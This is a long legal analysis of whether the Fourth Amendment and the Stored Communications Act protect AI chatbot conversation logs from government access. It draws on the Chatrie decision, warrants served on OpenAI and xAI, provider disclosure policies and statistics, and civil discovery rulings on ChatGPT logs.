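Kagan found the case for protection at least as strong as in *Carpenter*. Antenna records placed Carpenter's phone somewhere within an area of one-eighth to four square miles, on average 101 times a day. Location History could place a phone within about 20 meters, typically 720 times a day, and could estimate which floor it was on. Both kinds of record let police reconstruct a person's past movements without having decided in advance whom to watch.

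Kagan's next comparison, between phone companies' antenna records and Google's Location History, matters most for chat logs. Few people know that the antenna records exist, and hardly anyone would try to retrieve them. But Google's users consult their Location History, for example to remember a restaurant, and they can edit it. Kagan called it a "personal journal" and likened it to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which "a user reasonably views as his own" even if Google stores them.

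The government mainly argued that two hours of data reveals too little for obtaining it to count as a search. Kagan replied that one trip can show that someone visited a psychiatrist or a criminal defense lawyer. She also rejected any minimum, writing that where the Amendment gives protection, "the quality or quantity of information" that officers collect makes no difference. An officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only a rug has still searched the house, and the recordings in *Katz* lasted just 18 minutes. Officers also cannot know beforehand what a set of data will show, so whether they have conducted a search cannot depend on what they find.

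On the third-party doctrine, the government stressed that Location History was optional and that only about a third of Google's account holders used it. Kagan answered that Google had repeatedly urged people to turn it on, often warning that their devices would not "work correctly" otherwise. Google did not tell users in the prompt how precise the records would be or that it might give those records to the government.

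Kagan also refused to make protection depend on a feature's popularity. The government had conceded that the case would be "much closer" if 80 percent of active account holders had used Location History, and she asked how anyone could know in advance which features were popular enough. Sending an email or uploading a photo also takes a deliberate step, but in her view, people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

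### What the justices left open

The police in *Chatrie* had a warrant, so the Court's conclusion that they conducted a search did not settle whether the search was lawful. The Court left the Fourth Circuit to decide whether each step of the warrant rested on probable cause and described the search precisely enough, and whether the good-faith exception still applies. The decision therefore leaves open whether geofence warrants are valid, in whole or in part.

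Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, would have gone further. She thought at least the second and third steps were unconstitutional because officers, not a judge, chose whose data to open. The officers had first asked for more data on all 19 people and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. Her objection matters most for reverse searches, such as a demand to identify everyone who typed a certain prompt, and less for a more conventional warrant for one named suspect's chats.

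Gorsuch would have dropped the *Katz* test and asked whether the data belonged to Chatrie. In its agreement, Google called the data "your" information, let him edit, export and delete it, and promised to protect it from unauthorized access. Gorsuch reasoned that someone who gives car keys to a valet still owns the car.

In dissent, Justice Alito compared Google to Miller's bank because Google used customers' data for its own business, including advertising. Justice Barrett joined that part of his opinion. She accepted *Carpenter* but thought Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed his public movements.

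Alito, writing only for himself, also argued that an order to produce documents was historically not a search. The majority replied that *Carpenter* had already rejected the claim that such orders are never searches. That reply weakens the old warehouse cases Kerr described, in which a reasonable subpoena was enough to get private papers from a company.

Alito then asked where protection would end. He placed Amazon purchases, Venmo payments and Google searches "squarely within the third-party doctrine" and complained that the majority had given courts no way to tell which records *Carpenter* covers. Kagan did not say how she would classify those purchases, payments or searches.

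### Applying the reasoning to chat logs

The holding in *Chatrie* covers only location data, and lawyers disagree about how far its reasoning extends. *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy*, a commentary by the law firm Stevens & Lee, treats the reach of the third-party doctrine over digital information as unsettled. In *When Can the Government Get Your Data?*, the privacy scholar Daniel Solove (2026) reads the decision as sharply curtailing the doctrine. He finds three factors in it (the type of data, the method of surveillance and the amount collected) and thinks any one of them is enough to trigger protection. That reading may be too broad, because the majority relied on several features of Location History together and did not say that one alone would be enough.

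Two practicing lawyers combine *Chatrie* with *Warshak*, the Sixth Circuit's ruling on email, in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* (Suarez and Mieczkowski, 2026). They use *Warshak* to establish that stored content is private and *Chatrie* to answer the claim that the user gave it away. *Warshak* alone gives chatbot users less support, because it relied partly on the email provider being only an intermediary for messages to other people, which an AI company is not. *Chatrie* fills this gap because Google was not carrying Chatrie's location to anyone else either, and people often store documents and calendars for themselves.

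Chat logs are at least as revealing as location records. A phone's location may show that someone went to a clinic, while a chat log may contain the diagnosis and the person's fears about what will happen next. According to Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*, lawyers on a 2026 conference panel argued similarly before *Chatrie*, pointing to what people tell chatbots about illness, relationships and beliefs. Suarez and Mieczkowski add that a prompt is often a paragraph that discloses motive and state of mind, while a search query is a few words.

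Investigators want chat histories for the same reason. *ChatGPT como testigo* (Racovsky, 2026) cites a *Washington Post* count of at least 12 cases in two years that involved them. It also cites experts who say the chats show thought and intent with unprecedented clarity.

Some people use a chatbot only to fix their spelling. After *Chatrie*, that should not matter in an individual case, because the police do not know what a log contains until they read it. A court would still have to decide whether chat logs as a category are private enough to require a warrant, and the trivial ones are a weak reason to say no, since plenty of email is trivial too.

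Involuntary sharing is harder to argue for prompts, which users type deliberately, than for Location History, which ran in the background even when every Google app was closed. Chief Justice Roberts made a similar point at oral argument, telling Chatrie's lawyer, "You don't have to have that feature on your phone." The lawyer answered that sending an email is optional too, according to the Washington Examiner's *John Roberts questions ‘expectation of privacy’ for voluntarily shared location data*. Roberts later joined the majority, which made the same point about email, and typing a prompt seems no more voluntary than writing an email.

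It would be arbitrary to protect only the chats people type on a phone, because the AI company's log is the same when they type on a laptop. But a court that wanted to limit *Chatrie* could still point out that its language is about phones. The majority protected what people ordinarily do on a device they can hardly live without, and many people type their prompts on a laptop.

Whether users treat a chat log as their own depends on which copy the police want. A saved history fits the journal comparison well because the user can reopen, continue and delete it. The user did not write the model's replies, but the Court protected Location History entries even though Google's software generated them. Gorsuch's property test leads to much the same result for saved chats.

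The case for requiring a warrant is weaker for copies that users cannot see or edit. A conversation that a provider keeps for its own safety investigations after the user deletes it is more like a phone company's antenna records. In *Carpenter*, the Court still protected those records because of what they revealed, and the text of a deleted chat reveals as much as it did before. A safety classifier's score alone might not reveal as much. Names, payment details and login times are even closer to the records in *Miller* and *Smith*, two decisions the Court did not overrule.

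When a provider keeps conversations until someone deletes them, police can also easily look back at what a suspect was asking about long before anyone suspected a crime. Before chatbots, they would have had to rely on a diary the suspect might not have kept or a friend who might have forgotten what the suspect said.

### What this implies for a rule based on age

The majority refused to weigh how much data the police obtained. It did not discuss the data's age, which no one had reason to raise because Chatrie's records were less than a month old when police applied for them. *Chatrie* therefore does not strike down the 180-day rule, even for email.

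Still, the 180-day rule is difficult to reconcile with the Court's reasoning. If reading a chat log is a search on day 180, it is hard to see why it would not be one on day 181, when the log reveals the same things, the user can still open it, and it reached the company in the same way. The Court also treated the ability to reconstruct the past as a reason for protection, yet the rule makes older conversations easier for police to obtain.

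The majority's objection that an exception for short periods would be unclear applies less well to the 180-day rule. Kagan wrote that such an exception would leave everyone guessing whether the limit was two hours or six days, and whether police could ask for six hours in the morning and another six in the afternoon. Congress set a clear limit of 180 days for stored messages, although a conversation that continues for months is hard to date.

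The government could argue that courts should defer to the 180-day rule Congress set. Alito pointed out that in earlier decades the Court had often accepted reasonable legislative schemes instead of adding constitutional rules. But the investigators in *Carpenter* had also followed the Stored Communications Act, and the Court still held that they needed a warrant. If the Fourth Amendment protects chat logs, the detective cannot avoid that protection by waiting six months.

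### The case against protection

The closest contrary decision is *Commonwealth v. Kurtz*, in which the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google search records, as the lawyer William Fallon notes. A prompt is much like a search query, and people choose to type both. The Colorado Supreme Court had found a privacy interest in search history in *People v. Seymour* (2023), but it relied on the state's own constitution. *Kurtz* was decided before *Chatrie* and is harder to defend now that the U.S. Supreme Court has rejected the view that people give up privacy in what a service stores by choosing to use it. Until the Court says more about search records, though, prosecutors can cite *Kurtz* against chatbot users.

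Prosecutors can also quote the providers. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI asked a judge to dismiss a privacy suit, arguing that the plaintiff had agreed to terms that "expressly inform users" that the company may disclose their prompts to third parties. A prosecutor could ask why someone who accepted such terms should expect privacy from the police.

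The government made a similar argument in *Chatrie* and lost. It said that Chatrie had authorized Google to collect, keep and use his location, and Alito added that Google tells its users it may share location data with law enforcement. Since those terms did not defeat Chatrie's claim, similar terms probably should not defeat a chatbot user's. Even *Smith* supports the user here. The Court said in that case that constitutional protection should not depend on a private company's billing practices, and by the same reasoning it should not depend on which AI company a person chose.

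The argument is stronger where people read the chats. One reason Miller lost was that bank employees saw his checks in their normal work. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action alleging that staff at outside companies review millions of ChatGPT conversations without users' consent. If users did not know about such reviews, it is hard to say they accepted the risk. If a provider openly told users that its staff routinely read their chats, a court would have to decide whether that defeats the expectation of privacy, a question *Warshak* left open. Occasional safety reviews seem closer to the hotel maid's visits in that opinion, which do not defeat a guest's expectation of privacy.

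Prosecutors may also argue that a chatbot is the other party to a conversation. People who confide in a friend take the risk that the friend will tell the police, and *Miller* applied the same idea to the bank. Kagan reasoned that Chatrie had not really shared his data with Google, because he had not meant for anyone else to look at it or use it. A person who asks a chatbot for help does want the company's system to use the prompt, but that is different from wanting the company to know what it says. Google's users likewise wanted its systems to use their location to warn them about traffic and recommend places to visit.

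The growing use of plug-ins and agents could weaken users' claims. The Perkins Coie panel warned that a court might find no reasonable expectation of privacy where many companies can access the underlying data. If an AI agent books a flight for a suspect, the airline receives the dates and the passenger's name and keeps its own business record, which police can probably get as they got Miller's checks. But the booking should not expose the conversation in which the suspect explained why he wanted to leave the country, just as an email stays protected at the sender's provider even though the recipient has a copy. The risk is greater if a plug-in's maker receives the whole conversation and may use it for its own purposes. Even then, many users would have little idea which companies had received what, so it would be hard to call the sharing voluntary.

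### Heppner and the difference between privilege and privacy

The judicial opinion that seems most damaging to chatbot users concerned privilege, not the Fourth Amendment. In November 2025, FBI agents with a warrant searched the home of Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. They seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude. Heppner had used the chatbot to work out possible defenses after learning that he was a target of the investigation. His lawyers had not told him to do this, but they argued that the documents were privileged and that prosecutors therefore could not read them.

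In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, Judge Rakoff (2026) rejected Heppner's claim that his exchanges with Claude were privileged. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice, and Claude is not a lawyer. Rakoff wrote that the exchanges were not confidential either, because Anthropic said in its privacy policy that it collected prompts and replies, used them for training and might disclose them to third parties, including "governmental regulatory authorities". He quoted an order from the copyright litigation against OpenAI, in which another judge found that users had no substantial privacy interest in conversations they had "voluntarily disclosed" to the company. The separate rule protecting lawyers' preparatory work did not help Heppner because he had acted on his own.

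This reasoning concerns privilege, though it resembles the third-party doctrine and prosecutors will probably cite it that way. Privilege keeps evidence from the government even when the government has a valid warrant, so courts apply privilege narrowly. The Fourth Amendment only controls how the government gets the evidence. For example, a suspect's email to an accomplice about false invoices is not privileged, because neither of them is a lawyer, but under *Warshak* the police need a warrant to get it from the provider.

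Some commentators had compared a prompt to text typed into an online word processor. Rakoff correctly answered that using a word processor does not make a document privileged. But *Chatrie* lists documents on Google's servers among the things people reasonably expect to keep from the government, so the comparison still supports requiring a warrant for chat logs.

Heppner's lawyers did not challenge the search warrant, and the agents took the documents from his home, so Rakoff did not have to decide whether a subpoena to Anthropic would have been enough. He also wrote four months before *Chatrie*. His opinion cites an estimate that more than 800 million people use one AI platform every week, which makes it easier for users to argue that talking to a chatbot is now ordinary.

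Other judges may not follow him even on privilege. *Warner v. Gilbarco* was decided a week before his ruling, according to the NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor*, and AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* describes that decision as protecting legal work prepared with AI.

### Why no court has settled the question

In July 2026, Suarez and Mieczkowski wrote that neither the Supreme Court nor the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, had issued a controlling ruling on whether the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant for prompts. No later ruling was known to have decided the question by early December.

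*United States v. Kim*, a securities-fraud case in Manhattan, shows why courts may be slow to decide whether the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant for chat logs. On June 15 the defense asked Judge Schofield to block a demand for Kim's ChatGPT records, arguing that it was too broad and would expose privileged material. Inner City Press (2026) reported that she told OpenAI not to respond until she had ruled. Suarez and Mieczkowski write that she then refused to block the demand but left Kim free to claim privilege over particular items later. The government already had a warrant, so she did not have to decide whether it needed one.

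As long as investigators get warrants for chat logs, defendants will mostly argue about how much a warrant covers and whether probable cause supports it. Courts will directly face the question of whether a warrant is required only if the government seeks logs with a weaker process. A civil agency that cannot get a warrant might do this, or a police department might rely on the text of the Act and subpoena an old conversation. Large providers would probably refuse to comply, and a judge would then have to decide whether the subpoena was enough.

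## How investigators and litigants obtain chat logs today

In the known federal cases, investigators have avoided a fight over subpoenas by serving AI companies with warrants. Police can also find conversations on the user's phone, and companies sometimes report users on their own initiative. In a lawsuit, the opposing party can demand the logs.

### The warrants to OpenAI and xAI

The warrant that identified a ChatGPT user by a question about Sherlock Holmes and Q came from a long investigation. According to heise online's *Precedent*, Homeland Security agents had been looking since 2019 for a suspected administrator of at least 15 dark web forums. Some of the forums' content was child sexual abuse material. The forums had at least 300,000 users and ran on Tor, a network that hides people's IP addresses.

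The suspect had given an undercover agent two prompts and ChatGPT's replies. These had nothing to do with the crime but were unusual enough to point to one account. The warrant dated the Sherlock Holmes prompt to about April 18, 2025, and the Congressional Research Service says it demanded identifying data for that month. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, adds that the government sought payment data and details of the user's other conversations. OpenAI apparently complied by sending an Excel spreadsheet, whose contents are not public. The government has since arrested a suspect, though it may have identified him from other evidence.

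The agent could cite sections 2703(a), 2703(b)(1)(A) and 2703(c)(1)(A) together in the affidavit, as Pfefferkorn reports, because a warrant satisfies all three. The prompt was only about five months old, so the Act itself would have required a warrant if a court had treated the saved chat as an ECS backup.

The FBI's warrant for Grok prompts was more conventional, because the agents already knew whose account they wanted. They were investigating Simon Tuck, whom they accuse of harassing and threatening the husband of a woman he knew. Court Watch reports that the FBI obtained the warrant in January 2026 and received prompts that had generated about 200 pornographic videos of a woman who closely resembled the wife. Tuck also allegedly used Grok to write a complaint about the husband, which went to the husband's employer. The warrant to xAI was still sealed when Pfefferkorn wrote about it in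 2026, so it was not known whether the FBI had relied on the Act.

### Why the OpenAI warrant makes reverse prompt searches likely

In a reverse search, investigators give the provider a description and ask which users match it. Pfefferkorn thinks the OpenAI warrant was properly limited because it sought one account that had entered a specific prompt and received two long, specific replies. A false match was very unlikely. But if OpenAI can find one account this way, it can presumably list every account that entered a given prompt.

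A search for everyone who asked a chatbot a particular question can sweep in many innocent people. Suppose police find a body in a house where someone has scrubbed the carpet, and they ask OpenAI to identify everyone who asked ChatGPT that week how to remove blood from carpet. The list might include the killer, but most people on it would have asked because of a nosebleed, a pet or a small child. Pfefferkorn makes the same point about searches for a street address, which could come from an arsonist, a party guest or a pizza delivery driver.

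OpenAI has some grounds to refuse. Its government request policy requires enough information to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue" (OpenAI, 2026). The Sherlock Holmes warrant arguably met that standard, but the carpet request would not. However, a company policy does not bind a judge. Google's experience also suggests that demand can grow quickly. Pfefferkorn notes that after Google began complying with geofence warrants, they came to make up more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States.

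The constitutionality of reverse chatbot warrants is unsettled. The Congressional Research Service found no binding federal decision on them as of May 2026. In 2024, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that a geofence warrant was an unconstitutional general warrant, meaning one that lets officers rummage at will. In *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court did not decide whether geofence warrants are valid.

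An investigator might also try a reverse search with only a subpoena, arguing that OpenAI would disclose only a name. That argument seems weak, because when OpenAI confirms that a particular account typed a particular sentence, it discloses what the user wrote, which is content.

### Chats on the user's own device

Police can get chat logs without going to the AI company by opening the chatbot app on a suspect's phone. They did this in the vandalism case about smashed windshields, reportedly with the suspect's consent. Without consent, police generally need a warrant to search a phone, even one they seize during an arrest, under the Supreme Court's decision in *Riley v. California* (2014).

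The provider may never learn of such a search, so its promises to insist on a warrant and to warn its users do not help. The FBI likewise obtained Heppner's exchanges with Claude by searching his home.

When someone opens the app, it may load old conversations from the company's servers rather than from the phone. In *Riley*, the government conceded that officers' power to search people they arrest does not extend to files stored remotely. A careful officer would therefore ask for a warrant that covers the account as well as the phone. The app also shows only the history that the user can see, so police would have to go to the company for a recently deleted chat or a copy kept for safety review.

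A criminal charge does not always show where the government got a defendant's chats. In the prosecution over the Lachman and Palisades fires in California, the government alleges that the defendant asked ChatGPT, "Are you at fault if a fire is [lit] because of your cigarettes". The Congressional Research Service cites the exchange as evidence the government has used, but does not say whether it came from a device or from OpenAI.

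### What the companies require

OpenAI's policy, in force since January 1, 2026, is the clearest of the four. It requires a warrant or its equivalent for content of any age. Google has a similar rule and lists email messages, documents and photos as examples of content. Gemini chats seem to belong in the same category.

Anthropic promises only that it will require "valid legal process" and gives a subpoena or warrant as examples. SpaceX Super Intelligence, the renamed company that makes Grok, lists a subpoena, court order or warrant on its law enforcement page but doesn't specify which one it requires for each type of data.

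| Company | Prompts and replies | Account records |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Warrant or equivalent | Subpoena, court order or warrant |
| Google | Warrant | Subpoena for basic records; court order for other records in criminal cases |
| Anthropic | Valid legal process, such as a subpoena or warrant | Valid legal process, such as a subpoena or warrant |
| SpaceXSI | Appropriate legal process, such as a subpoena, court order or warrant | Appropriate legal process, such as a subpoena, court order or warrant |

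Anthropic and SpaceXSI have vaguer policies, and neither has publicly ruled out handing over a chat in response to a subpoena. A detective who wanted to test the 180-day rule on a chat log would therefore have more reason to start with one of them than with OpenAI. Either company might still refuse, though. Anthropic's report on government requests uses a search warrant as its example of a demand for content, and the FBI got a warrant for Grok.

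For business accounts, Anthropic generally asks the government to request data from the customer first. If the fraud suspect had used an employer's Claude account, the detective might therefore end up requesting the chat logs from the employer.

### How many requests the companies receive

The government still asks for few chat logs, but the number of requests is rising fast. The table shows how many requests OpenAI received in three half-year periods, according to its reports for late 2024 and late 2025 and its *Trust & transparency* page for 2026.

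| Type of request | July–December 2024 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content records | 57 | 224 | 620 |
| Content | 13 | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency | 1 | 10 | 28 |

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 content requests, covering 84 accounts; 146 of 224 non-content requests, covering 307 accounts; and one of ten emergency requests, covering one account.

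Anthropic's numbers are much smaller. It reported no requests for the first half of 2025. In the second half, it received two content requests covering eight accounts and provided data for both. It also received 20 non-content requests covering 55 accounts and provided data for seven of them. It received no emergency requests.

These figures leave out national security demands, which US law allows companies to report only in broad ranges. OpenAI reported 0 to 249 for the second half of 2025, so the actual number could be anywhere from zero to more than three times the number of ordinary content requests.

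These figures also leave out reports that companies make without a government request. Federal law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, and the Stored Communications Act has an exception for those reports. OpenAI made 126,597 of them in the first half of 2026, about 160 times the number of government requests in the table for that period. Anthropic (2026) made 15,079. Many of these reports probably concern uploaded images rather than conversations, but they show how much information can reach the authorities without a warrant.

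### Preservation requests, account records and secrecy orders

Preservation requests under section 2703(f), which don't need a judge's approval, matter more for chats than for most email because OpenAI and Anthropic normally erase deleted conversations within 30 days. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received seven preservation requests covering 29 accounts, more than the number of accounts from which investigators obtained content.

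The provider discloses nothing at this stage. Kerr has argued that copying someone's account for the government is still a seizure under the Fourth Amendment. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), partly because the user could still access the account and the government could not read the copy without further legal process. That reasoning fits less well when a user has deleted a chat, because the request then overrides the user's decision to delete it.

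Preservation can also keep a chat long enough for the warrant requirement to lapse under the 180-day rule. Suppose a chat is ten days old when the detective asks the company to preserve it. The first 90 days and one renewal would keep it until day 190. If a court treated the chat as an ECS backup throughout, the text of the Act would require a warrant for the first 180 days but let the detective wait and use a subpoena after that.

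Subpoenas for account records are more routine than warrants for chats. OpenAI received more than four times as many non-content requests as content requests in the first half of 2026. Section 2703(c) does not require the government to tell the customer when it seeks account records. An investigator may start with a subpoena to confirm that an account belongs to the suspect, then use the answer to support an application for a warrant for the chats.

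OpenAI and Anthropic promise to tell users about government demands unless the law forbids it or an exception such as an emergency applies. OpenAI says it gives notice before disclosing the data. A court can block this notice with a secrecy order under section 2705(b), for as long as the court considers appropriate. OpenAI says it notifies users once the order expires. By then, it is too late for users to object before the government reads their chats, and only the company could have objected for them. Pfefferkorn asks whether OpenAI would contest a demand in that situation, or has ever fought to have a secrecy order lifted.

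### When the company reports its own user

Section 2702(b)(8) allows, but does not require, a provider to give content to the government without legal process in an emergency. The provider must believe in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires it to disclose related communications without delay. OpenAI asks police who request an emergency disclosure to explain why they have no time to get a warrant or other legal process.

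A company can also alert law enforcement to a threat the police don't know about. In 2026, OpenAI told the FBI about a 25-year-old Florida man who had written to ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese account of a *USA Today* story, reports that federal agents gave two months of his chats to the local sheriff's office in May. The woman had kept screenshots of threatening messages he had sent her. Police arrested him in May, and in August he pleaded guilty to three charges, including aggravated stalking, in return for eight years' probation and no prison time.

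The records the sheriff's office received contained his messages but none of ChatGPT's replies. A deputy who read the messages saw signs of rehearsal and planning rather than vague venting. The replies might still have mattered to a court, since they could show whether he was responding to ChatGPT's suggestions or ignoring its calming replies.

OpenAI decided not to tell the police about Jesse Van Rootselaar, who later killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on February 10, 2026. An automated system had flagged her account in June 2025, and human reviewers considered a police report. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote that the company banned the account but did not see "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a report. Van Rootselaar then used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only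 after authorities had released her name.

O'Leary said OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible and would now report the 2025 account. Reviewers can now consider a risk imminent even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. This may catch more real threats, but it also makes the legal basis for reporting them less certain. If the Act covers ChatGPT, the emergency exception applies only when the company believes that the danger requires disclosure without delay, so a worrying conversation alone is not enough. Another exception covers messages that a provider obtained inadvertently and that appear to concern a crime. OpenAI would have difficulty using it for chats that the company deliberately scans for threats.

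Looser criteria also increase the risk of reporting people who never meant to act. In October 2026, *'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that deputies had arrested a Florida woman at home after Anthropic flagged a chat in which she allegedly threatened to "shoot up" a sheriff's office. She faces a second-degree felony charge, according to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026). The arrest report is the source for Anthropic's role, which the company had not confirmed, according to *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (Tech Times UK, 2026).

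### Civil subpoenas and the user's own copy

Suppose the victim of the invoice fraud sues the suspect and wants the same conversation the detective wants. The victim's lawyer can issue a subpoena but cannot get a search warrant. If the Act covers the AI company and the chat, the subpoena will probably fail. Section 2702 bars a covered provider from disclosing content to anyone unless an exception applies, and none of the exceptions mentions civil subpoenas. Section 2703 lets only governmental entities compel disclosure.

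Courts have applied this rule to email for years. In *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006), Apple subpoenaed a website's email host to find out who had leaked its product plans to the site. A California appeals court refused to enforce the subpoena because Congress had made no exception for civil discovery.

The Act does let a provider give private parties non-content records, such as account records, so a litigant may be able to use a subpoena to learn who is behind an anonymous account. OpenAI (2026) says on its civil requests page that it accepts subpoenas issued by or properly registered with a California court and will produce only what the law permits. It does not say there how it applies the Act to chats.

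Litigants usually ask the user for the chat logs. Federal discovery rules cover documents in a party's "possession, custody, or control", and users can generally open or export their saved history. A user who deletes relevant chats after he expects a lawsuit could face penalties. OpenAI says it may object to a subpoena for an opposing party's data if the lawyer has not first exhausted efforts to get the data from that party.

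This approach has gaps, as do the SEC's subpoenas to email users. It may not help the victim if the user has already deleted the conversation.

### How The New York Times obtained 20 million conversations

The situation is different when the AI company is itself the defendant. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had copied its articles to train its models and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduced them. Other news organizations brought similar claims. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's answers as evidence of what it did, and had no interest in any particular user.

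On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order overrode the 30-day deletion period for most consumer accounts, including for chats that users had deleted. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with zero-retention agreements. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on September 26, but it had to retain the logs it had already saved.

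For several months, the order meant that a detective with a warrant might still have been able to get a conversation after the user deleted it, though it gave police no new power to read chats. The users were not parties to the lawsuit, and most had no practical way to object.

The news organizations first sought 120 million conversations. OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million, then proposed to search it and hand over only the conversations that seemed relevant, arguing that 99.99 percent of the sample had nothing to do with the case. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample after removing identifying details, and Stein upheld that decision on January 5, 2026. Conversations that did not reproduce articles could still matter to OpenAI's defense that its copying was fair use, for example by showing how rare such reproduction was.

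De-identification and court-ordered confidentiality reduce the risk to users but do not remove it. A program can delete names and phone numbers more easily than it can recognize that a detailed account of a divorce would identify the person who wrote it.

In July 2026, the news organizations asked the court to sanction OpenAI, as ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) reported. They accused it of deleting ChatGPT logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search ChatGPT's outputs for the organizations' content, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. The second allegation, if true, suggests that OpenAI could carry out a reverse search more easily than outsiders had known. On November 2, Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reported that the parties were still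 waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the copyright claims without a trial.

### The Tumbler Ridge ruling on the Act

Victims, their families and the British Columbia government are also suing OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Van Rootselaar's chats are central to their claim that the company was negligent. OpenAI asked the court to keep the chats secret and cited the Stored Communications Act as one reason.

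On December 3, 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley of the federal court in Northern California largely refused. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she found OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. She ordered the release of most of the material on December 8, but allowed narrow redactions and held back conversations about making weapons and explosives.

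The finding is limited because Corley was deciding whether OpenAI had justified secrecy for documents in a lawsuit. A court can find that a company failed to prove a statute applies without holding that the statute never applies. She also did not have to decide what process the government needs to obtain a chat log. Still, litigants can cite the ruling when an AI company says the Act prevents it from answering their subpoenas, and OpenAI accepts civil subpoenas from that court.

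If courts firmly held that the Act does not cover ChatGPT, OpenAI would no longer need the emergency exception to report a user. But police could no longer use the Act to make OpenAI preserve chats without a court order.

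## Whether older chat logs should be easier to obtain

Congress may eventually have to write a rule for chatbots, and it could copy the 180-day cutoff from the 1986 law. The Justice Department has twice told Congress that the cutoff has no principled basis for email. But chat logs differ enough from email that the old reasons for the cutoff might apply better to them, so each reason is worth reexamining.

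### Whether people abandon old chats

McCutcheon explains the intuition behind the abandonment argument with ordinary mail. If someone leaves a letter unopened at the post office for more than a year, it is fair to assume they don't want it. Many chats look similarly abandoned. A person asks how long to boil an egg, reads the answer and never opens the conversation again, although they could have deleted it at any time.

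But nobody ever collected that letter, while a chatbot user has already read nearly everything in the chat history. The history stays with the company because the service stores it there. McCutcheon compares online storage to a post office that keeps a copy of everything and lets people read their mail only on the premises. Nobody could tell from how long a letter had been there whether its owner still wanted it.

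People often keep things because they matter. In *Written Statement of Marc J. Zwillinger* (2010), Zwillinger told a House subcommittee that a typical user's most private emails are the older ones they have reread and decided to save, while the unopened ones are mostly advertising. Social media research provides some evidence for this. In a survey in *Empirical Understanding of Deletion Privacy* (2020), 74 percent of participants said it was at least slightly important to be able to see their own old posts. Chats are not posts, but some participants in *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025) wanted to review their chatbot conversations to see how these had affected their well-being.

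A user can also benefit from an old chat without reopening it. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) reports that chatbots feed the model both memories the user has asked to save and "reference memories" that the provider's software infers from past chats. A user who mentioned a nut allergy 14 months ago may still be getting recipes without nuts.

Abandonment in property law depends on conduct showing that the owner meant to give something up. Although some chats are forgotten, failing to delete one is weak evidence of that intent. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), a small study of students, reports that only two participants mentioned having deleted chat histories before the study began. Deleting a chat is the clearest way to give it up, and someone who does that usually wants nobody to have it.

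### Whether a chat becomes the company's business record

The House Judiciary Committee's 1986 comparison of old messages to business records is more plausible for AI companies than it was for email companies. In 2010, Zwillinger could argue that cloud customers generally gave the provider no broad right to review their files or use them for its own purposes, but many chatbot users now give such rights. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You*, compared five chatbot services and examined how providers may reuse conversations for purposes such as training and advertising.

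However, the company starts using a chat long before day 181. OpenAI can select an advertisement while the conversation is still going on. If business use turns a conversation into a company record, it does so within minutes, so the argument for weaker protection applies to new chats as much as old ones.

A copy kept for safety review is the best candidate for a business record, because the company keeps it for its own reasons, sometimes after the user has deleted the original. But that is true from the day the company makes the copy. A legislature that took this argument seriously would therefore consider mainly why the company holds a copy, not how old it is.

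### How much of a saved history is more than 180 days old

The House committee also believed that most email systems, if not all, "only keep copies for a few months", which would mean that few messages were stored for more than 180 days.

The same rule would cover a much larger share of a chat history. If someone uses a chatbot at a steady rate and keeps everything for n days, the share of the history older than 180 days is 1 − 180/n, or zero if n is 180 or less. Most people probably use chatbots more than they did at first, which lowers that share, so the table also gives the share if use doubles every year.

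| Length of saved history | Share older than 180 days, steady use | Share older than 180 days, use doubling every year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0% | 0% |
| 90 days | 0% | 0% |
| 1 year | 51% | 42% |
| 18 months | 67% | 55% |
| 3 years | 84% | 67% |

The 90-day row is roughly the retention period Congress had in mind. The 18-month row matches Gemini's default, under which about two-thirds of a steady user's history would be more than 180 days old and have weaker protection. For a ChatGPT user who has saved everything for three years, the warrant requirement would cover only the most recent sixth of their history.

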